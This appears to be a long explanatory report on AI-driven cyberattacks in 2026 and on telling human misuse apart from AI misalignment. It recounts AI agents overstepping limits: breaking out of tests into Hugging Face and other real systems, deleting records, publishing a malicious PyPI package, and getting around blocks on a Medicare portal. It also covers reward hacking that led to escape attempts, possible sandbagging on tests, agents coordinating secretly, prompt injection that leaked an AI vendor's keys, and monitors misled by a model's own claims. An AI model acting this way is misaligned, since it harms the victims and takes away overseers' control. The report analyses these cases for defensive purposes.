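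AI-written code is a weak warning sign by itself because so many honest programmers use AI. Attackers can also build tools with AI so quickly that they can discard them after one use, so recognising one tool may not help to catch the next. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google investigated a group that used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours.

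Attacks on many targets at once are a strong sign of automation, but a single victim can't see how widespread they are. In early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries in about five weeks, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026). The attacker tried commonly reused passwords on login pages left open to the internet, and gave up on networks that resisted. Each owner would have seen a few failed logins, if anything, but Amazon detected the campaign because it could observe many networks.

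### Malware that changes and behaviour that doesn't

Security software has traditionally recognised malware by its signature, which is either a fingerprint computed from the file's contents or a distinctive stretch of code. Changing a single character gives the file a new fingerprint. A distinctive stretch of code survives small edits but not a full rewrite, which the AI agents of the Russian group GTG-20006 could do on demand.

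Anthropic found that GTG-20006's malware could also freeze security updates on a victim's computer, so the computer would not receive new malware signatures. Many other attackers log in with stolen passwords and need no malware, which leaves nothing for a signature to match.

Some security software records what programs and accounts do and compares it with their normal behaviour. GTG-20006 repeatedly rebuilt its malware, but it still had to collect passwords saved in browsers, add its own devices to victims' cloud accounts and export whole mailboxes. Defenders can set an alarm for each of those actions. A computer that suddenly stops receiving security updates should also set off an alarm.

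Behaviour alarms can also be set off by innocent activity, such as an employee buying a new phone or moving a mailbox, which is far more common than an attack. A patient attacker can hide by copying only a few dozen emails a day. This gives up much of the benefit of an AI agent's speed, but one person could still run slow agents inside a hundred networks at once.

Defenders have also started using language models to examine suspicious files. SiliconANGLE reports that some malware contains extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make the scanning model refuse to read the file. A company can easily counter this by treating a refusal as a warning sign.

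### Stolen AI accounts and sudden bills

LLMjacking means using a stolen account to run AI models at the owner's expense. Sysdig's researchers coined the word in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). The thief usually takes an API key, a long password that a company's software uses to send requests to a model, with the charges billed to the company. Programmers often leave these keys in published code, and some malware now searches for them in the settings files of coding assistants, according to SecurityBrief US.

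Mandiant dealt with several thefts of AI access in 2026. It saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and total bills of up to $1 million before the victims cut the thieves off, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). In one case, the thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. CrowdStrike found a hijacked account that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Shivam, 2026).

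The bill is usually a late sign. Before it arrives, an owner may see tiny test requests, which one group kept small enough not to trigger alerts. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders switched on AI services for victims who had not been using any. Some created hidden administrator accounts, one of which looked like an internal tool for reducing bills.

The thieves often sell the access. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* describes groups that break in and separate "LLM Mixers" that pool the stolen accounts and sell subscriptions to other criminals. One of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legal subscription. Other services offer discounts of up to 97 percent, and some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account, according to LB.ua's *FT*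 (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

People who buy access to AI models from resellers are also at risk. Anthropic found a group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' real Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

Attackers can also use stolen access to pay for more theft. In October 2026, agents running on the attack framework ARTEX searched the internet for badly protected AI applications, took their keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents used this pool to pay for their next searches, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Attackers who do this need almost no budget, and budget was one of the few remaining limits on the number of attacks.

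A sudden rise in a stolen account's bill is more likely to expose thieves who resell access than a careful attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardest test network cost $168, which many companies would not notice on a monthly cloud bill. A spending limit caps the loss but does not identify the thief, so account owners also need to check where requests come from and what they contain.

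GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, broke into hotel-booking and financial companies, and in one case sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for stolen data, before it turned to AI companies. The group hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read, which caused the system to reveal the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The group used these keys to continue the same attack and start others. It later tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

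Anthropic says the group was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, and never got into Anthropic's own systems. A criminal who only wants cheap computing does not need an unreleased model, so attacks on the testers and suppliers who work with such models are a more worrying sign than the theft of an ordinary key.

### What decoys and careless attackers reveal

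An agent that runs on a stolen model has to send that model its instructions, so defenders can capture them with a decoy. Researchers at Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026 an attack agent connected to it and sent its complete working instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

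The instructions came with about 74 tools for finding targets, exploiting websites, stealing databases and controlling hacked machines. They told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, and to install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The operators had added text meant to override a commercial model's safeguards. By October 21, when Symantec published its report, the decoy had received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were only attempts to find open models or try out stolen keys.

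Symantec's decoy did not run any of the attacker's tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The captured instructions therefore show what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not whether it succeeded against a real victim.

Amazon's decoys collected the working memory of ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5. These records named hundreds of targets and showed that the operators had told agents to work through a list of countries in order, prefer companies to personal projects and leave out targets in mainland China. Amazon warned customers who might be affected. It could not check the agents' claims of success on other systems, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Some of these claims may be false, because researchers at the security firm Check Point found that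 ARTEX agents sometimes invent successes.

Decoys can also give early warning of a new flaw. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that MadPot detected the attack on the PHP flaws before they were published. But the warning time for new AI systems is very short. Infobae reports that the median time before someone attacked a new decoy with an exploit for AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

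Attackers' own servers are the other main source of warning signs for outsiders. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 of them sat in two blocks of identical hosting, so the number of separate users is probably much smaller. Only 155 also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat, and a legitimate security tester could have set up any of the rest. Google found clearer evidence on a server that was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys.

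These sources over-represent careless people, since skilled state hackers are less likely to leave a folder open or send their plans to a stranger's server.

### Signs that point towards catastrophe

The signs in this table are inferred from the disasters and cases described earlier, and nobody seems to have tested whether they predict attacks. Most criminals want money, so an intruder's behaviour is most alarming when it would not help anyone make money.

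| Sign | Why it may be ordinary crime or spying | What would make it more alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in control systems | Spies map them, and testers study them | Work on safety equipment, or tests on the same controller that one plant uses |
| Destroyed backups | Gangs do this to force victims to pay | No working way to restore the data |
| Code that spreads by itself | Some criminals use it to mine cryptocurrency | No ransom demand and nothing stolen |
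| Control of a major supplier | Thieves want its customers' data | Intruders learn how to send out updates or shut the service down |
| Access to many similar organisations | Automated scans find whoever is exposed | Hidden access to many hospitals or power companies, left unused |

Destroyed backups are weaker evidence of a catastrophic attack than they may seem. Mandiant's investigations of 2025 attacks found that some ransomware gangs also wrecked victims' recovery systems before encrypting anything, according to ComplexDiscovery.

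Some warning signs are much stronger evidence of destructive intent than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that one intruder in 1,000 wants destruction for its own sake. If 80 percent of these intruders wipe backups, and so do 40 percent of the others, an intruder who wipes backups has about a 1 in 500 chance of being destructive. If half of the destructive intruders study a plant's safety controllers, but only one in 1,000 of the others does, an intruder who studies them has about a 1 in 3 chance of being destructive.

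A ransom note does not rule out sabotage, as NotPetya showed. A better test is whether the data can be recovered. In August 2026 somebody tried to plant hidden instructions in one of Amazon's decoys. The instructions would have made a visiting AI agent write ransomware. Computertrends reports that the sample included a key for restoring the files. Amazon thought the person was probably just trying out the technique.

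Real cases can be ambiguous for weeks. In October, Microsoft connected ARTEX to a break-in affecting customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and ConnectWise took some of its cloud services offline. The FBI said the attackers had used ConnectWise's cloud backup product to reach its customers' accounts. IBTimes UK points out that the figure of more than 2,250 customers counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed break-ins.

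The ConnectWise case involved a shared supplier, a backup product and a state-linked group that was not seeking a ransom. It could have been ordinary espionage, and the FBI's account does not describe sabotage. But the access needed to read customers' mail may also help intruders shut down customers' systems, so defenders had good reason to treat the intrusion as preparation for sabotage until they had removed the intruders.

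### Where nobody is looking

Open-weight models are the largest blind spot for AI developers. The FBI examined ARTEX systems that attackers controlled and found that they most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Suspected members of UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, installed an open-weight model inside their victims' own cloud systems so they could use it without sending any requests outside, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The victim might still notice an unexplained load on its processors.

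Attackers can hide among genuine customers by using stolen accounts. The hacktivist GTG-50029 rotated through stolen keys so that the attack traffic mixed with the owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. A developer that cuts off a stolen key also cuts off an innocent company, and the attacker may have others ready.

When an attacker splits work among models from different developers, each developer sees only part of the attack. The FortiGate attacker relied mainly on one commercial AI tool but used another for help moving through a particular victim's network. The main tool's developer may have seen none of this lateral movement, which is the strongest marker of a high-risk account in Anthropic's data, and the other developer may have seen it without the earlier activity that would explain it. Developers could close some of this gap by sharing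 the addresses and instruction files they find, but they would have to avoid exposing innocent users' conversations.

Legitimate testing looks the same as an attack until somebody checks whether it was authorized. The security company Arctic Wolf found criminals using AntiFox, an offshoot of ARTEX built for testing, to hunt for cloud passwords, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. The network's owner can ask its own testers whether they are responsible, but an AI developer usually has only the user's word that they have permission.

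### Who can act, and how fast

| Who | What they can do | Time available or taken |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Block a request, ban an account, warn the owner of a stolen key | Seconds to block, but ten days to trace GTG-1002 |
| Owner of the network | Cut off a machine, suspend an account, protect the backups | Under ten minutes in Sysdig's case |
| Owner of the AI account | Cancel the key, switch off the service | Hours, with charges that can pass $100,000 in a day |
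| Cloud and security companies | Warn customers, block the attackers' servers | Days to weeks |
| Government | Warn whole industries, pursue the attackers | About three months for ARTEX |

The FBI's figure for ARTEX covers the period from August 2026, by which time the misuse had begun, to its public alert on November 13. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access in less than three hours. The tool's developer had withdrawn it on October 8, but copies were still spreading. A public alert is therefore most useful to organisations that the attackers have not reached yet. The FBI asked organisations to restrict access to administration services, watch for unusual sign-ins and changes to administrator rights, and keep their security logs. It also asked victims to report to a local field office or its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

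If an attack inside a network takes ten minutes, a person who reads the alarm the next morning will be too late to stop it. Software has to respond first, but it will often be wrong because real attacks are rare compared with the harmless activity it checks. Organisations can limit the harm from false alarms by automating only the steps they can quickly undo. A hospital could let software disconnect a receptionist's computer at 3 a.m., because a false alarm would interrupt one person's work for a few minutes. It should have a doctor or engineer on call before anyone disconnects the intensive care unit. Backups that no network account can delete would let the hospital restore its data even if every alarm failed.

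## Telling human misuse from an AI acting on its own

A hospital can cut off an intruder without knowing whether a person directed the attack, but the next steps depend on the answer. If a criminal directed it, the police can look for that person and the AI developer can close their account. If a company's test agent broke in without anyone asking it to, there is nobody to arrest, and the same model may be doing the same thing elsewhere. Both kinds of attack hit real organisations in 2026.

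### What the victim can see

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and datasets, with no criminal involved. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and they had escaped from the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Beardslee retraces their route in *Episode II*, a blog post for the security company Securonix. The models used a malicious dataset to get code running on one machine, gained wider access rights there, collected passwords and keys, and moved into internal systems. A ransomware gang attacking a hospital goes through the same stages.

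Human misuse and an AI acting on its own leave similar traces because a network's logs record what an account did, not why. A criminal's agent and a test agent acting on its own may run on the same model and use the same tools. Very fast activity suggests a machine, but it doesn't show who set the machine's goal. A ransom demand points to a person, but spies don't leave one, so its absence doesn't rule out human misuse.

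OpenAI's own records held the evidence that settled whether the Hugging Face breach was human misuse or an AI acting on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that even OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the breach.

### The two dangers compared

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful aim | A person | The way the model pursues its task, which its training shaped |
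| Models that matter | Those attackers can use, download or steal | Those, plus unreleased models inside AI companies |
| Where signs appear | The user's requests and account history | The model's conduct under innocent instructions |
| Threat of punishment | Deters some people | Cannot deter a model, but may make its developer more careful |
| Main safeguards | Refusals, bans, identity checks, delayed release | Better training, isolated test systems, monitoring of the company's own agents |

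A developer can limit misuse by holding a model back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.) The delay gave defenders time, but it could not prevent misalignment in a model already running inside the company. OpenAI had never released the model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

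In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that misalignment was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use of its models inside the company than through customers' use. Agents inside the company may be able to reach its code, its security systems and the training of the next model. METR studied the same danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

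When a model acts on its own, the user's history may show nothing suspicious, because the user is an employee running a test or a customer asking an ordinary question. Developers have to look at the model's own behavior, such as attempts to leave its test environment. OpenAI had signs like this weeks before the Hugging Face breach and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had also coordinated the attack on a secret message board.

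Prison deters some criminals, but a court cannot imprison a model. It can fine the company that built the model, though computer-crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise that an outside partner had built. The instructions described a fictional target and told Claude it had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was misconfigured and was online. As is normal in such tests, Anthropic had switched off its safeguards against hacking.

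- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
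- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, before Anthropic knew of the January case, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. If that were the whole explanation, the attacks would have been accidents, and correcting the mistake should have stopped them.

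Anthropic tested this by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when given more clues that the attack was unauthorised. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the target was not simulated did not meaningfully change its actions, although the model mentioned possible real harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the real case may have been luck.

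Anthropic therefore withdrew its July explanation. It now blames two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task even if that could do harm. Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. It also found no sign that the agents had an aim beyond the assigned exercise, tried to hide evidence or cooperated with each other.

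The company had been slow to adopt this view publicly. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised it for telling Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, a statement it later walked back.

Both explanations are partly right. None of the four break-ins would have happened if the internet had been properly cut off, but the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on. In a separate test, the UK's AISI gave the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model still took 17 unsanctioned actions, the Australian news agency AAP reported.

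An Anthropic experiment suggests how such conduct could arise. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and reward hacking means earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Anthropic found loopholes, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10 percent of its training environments, according to ITmedia's report on the company's new safety measures. Its researchers then trained a model on 80 environments chosen because they allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment, attack other organisations' systems and change how its rewards were calculated. It had not done so to a similar degree before the training. The experiment shows that bad training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the four break-ins.

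### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent by asking it to research public spending on medicine. The agent went to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and was blocked from some of the information. "The AI agent found a way around those blocks," said Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government called the effects minor.

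OpenAI found the breach on August 11, in a review of misaligned activity that it had begun after the Hugging Face incident. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

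OpenAI's public conclusion about the cause was that "our models took actions we did not intend." It gave no explanation as detailed as Anthropic's. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law is suited to AI agents.

Some critics think talk of an AI acting on its own lets companies off too lightly. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made this argument about Hugging Face in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said people had chosen to switch off safeguards and the system had followed its instructions. His point is fair for the hacking exercises, where people had told the models to break into something, but it fits the Medicare case less well, because the agent's task was to look up statistics. The Medicare breach is the clearer example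 of misalignment, though it did far less damage than Mythos 5's package could have done.

### Cases that mix the two

Suppose a gang tells an agent to encrypt one clinic's billing records and leaves it running overnight. The agent finds that the clinic shares a network with the regional ambulance service, and encrypts the ambulance dispatch system too. The gang's misuse started the attack, and misalignment made it worse. ARTEX's operators told their agents to leave out targets in mainland China, and the agents could similarly have attacked those targets anyway.

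A model may help with an attack because someone told it the work was authorised. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations in 2025 got Claude Code's help this way. This was misuse, because the harmful aim was the criminal's. But Claude also wrote the ransom notes, which hardly fit an authorised security test. A model that still accepts the cover story at that point has a problem much like the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

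The hardest case to classify is a stolen model with unintended aims. A thief might steal an unreleased model that learned in training to seize any access it could, and use it to attack one bank. The model might break into the bank as directed and then into the bank's suppliers, which neither the thief nor the developer wanted.

Three questions help to sort these cases:

1. Did any person want this harm?
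2. Would the model have stopped if it had been given the true facts?
3. Would it do the same for an honest user?

| Case | A person wanted this harm? | True facts would have stopped the model? | Same for an honest user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang's agent spreads to the ambulance service | Only part of it | Perhaps not | Possibly |
| A criminal falsely claims authorisation | Yes | Probably, if the model is well trained | No |
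| A stolen model attacks the bank's suppliers | No, only the attack on the bank | No | Probably |
| The Medicare breach | No | Unknown, but refusals did not | Yes |

(Apart from the Medicare row, the answers are judgements about invented or simplified cases.)

The first question fails when nobody can find the person, or when the person lies. A state that shut down a foreign power company could blame a runaway agent. The question also doesn't cover human recklessness. Somebody who switches off an agent's safeguards and leaves it running unattended may not want to cause harm, but has accepted the risk.

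To answer the second question, an investigator needs the model and a full record of what it did. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own servers won't hand those over. Even developers can get unclear results, as Anthropic did when its research model stopped in the real case but continued in most reruns.

The third question depends on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the result may not show how they would act against a real company. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that models may also deliberately do badly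 on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person told them to. The test score would be the same in either case.

It is also hard to classify a case where someone deliberately trains a hidden aim into a model. Anthropic's August report treats this "deliberately engineered misalignment" as a form of misalignment and rates the risk as low. Under the definitions used here, it is misuse because a person chose the aim, but the model's other users could not tell that from its behavior.

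Victims will rarely be able to answer these questions alone. Reporting an AI-driven break-in to the large AI developers as well as the police would help, because a developer can search its records for the attack.

### Which danger is more urgent

People who put misuse first start from who has done the damage so far. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that governments, criminals and others can do terrible damage with AI tools whether or not the tools are autonomous. Its two authors see little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. (The title refers to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to disaster.)

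People were behind NotPetya, the Change Healthcare attack and the ARTEX campaigns of 2026. By contrast, Anthropic's first search found three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The models in those six runs had also been told to hack something. A criminal looks for the victims least able to tolerate being offline, while an AI acting on its own harms whoever is in the way of its task.

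The other side can reply that the Medicare agent got around a refusal without anyone telling it to, and that whether it "wanted" to makes no difference to the victim. The harm was small partly because the task was small. If companies give similar agents access to power grids or hospital networks, the same behavior could do much more damage.

People who rank misalignment above misuse do so mainly because of where they expect AI development to lead. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz expects that if this continues, it will go badly and probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong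 or that companies could stop. Criminals mostly get models months after the developers do, so the developers' own AI agents may be the first to have a dangerous new ability.

Better behaviour may not be enough to offset this. In an earlier post, *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz repeats Anthropic's observation that its best-aligned model so far can still be the one whose failures are most dangerous, because people give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less. For example, a hypothetical new model that fails half as often per task but does ten times as many tasks will produce five times as many failures.

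Anthropic rated the risk from its own models' misalignment as "very low" for the summer of 2025 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). By August 2026 the company had raised the rating to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's evidence far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker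 than outsiders would have thought.

METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Its main reason for judging the risk low was the models' limited ability, which protects people only until the next models arrive. The review was also fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

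Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. For hacking over the next year or so, misuse looks like the larger danger, because many people already have the motive and good enough models. That could change by 2028, when developers may have given far more capable agents much more to do. A single incident can also be evidence of both dangers. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) called the Hugging Face breach a real example of an alignment failure that also gives some idea of what malicious people may try.

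### Measures that work against both

Safeguards built to stop criminals can also stop a model acting on its own, because they respond to what the model does, whoever intended it. Anthropic checked its current defences against the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The classifiers that block hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three. Its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, also caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The checks on Claude Code's unattended actions would have stopped two of the three.

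A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A criminal who falsely claims to be a security tester exploits the same weakness. Monitors should therefore give more weight to actions than to explanations, whether from a user or from the model.

Ordinary security measures help against both human misuse and an AI acting on its own. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mainly as failures of containment, and argues that basic cyber security still decides the outcome. Fixing software flaws quickly and protecting backups limits the damage whether the attacker is a person or an AI. If AI companies protect their model files well, it is harder for a thief to steal a model and for a model to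 copy itself elsewhere.

Clear limits on a task also help. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an exercise is properly isolated before it starts, list the permitted targets and actions in the instructions, and watch the model and its network traffic live. A company that uses agents for its own security tests could do the same. A monitor could then stop any agent that goes beyond the listed targets and actions, including one that an intruder has taken over.

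Faster disclosure would help victims of both human misuse and AIs acting on their own. OpenAI took 30 days to report the Medicare breach after finding it, and if the way in had still been open, a criminal could have used it during that time.

Other measures help with only one of the two dangers. Banning accounts doesn't stop a company's own agents from acting on their own. Training a model to follow its operator's instructions more faithfully should reduce misalignment, but it also makes an open-weight model more useful to a criminal who downloads it and becomes its operator. Training a model to check whether it has permission, and to stop when the evidence contradicts what it has been told, could help with both dangers.
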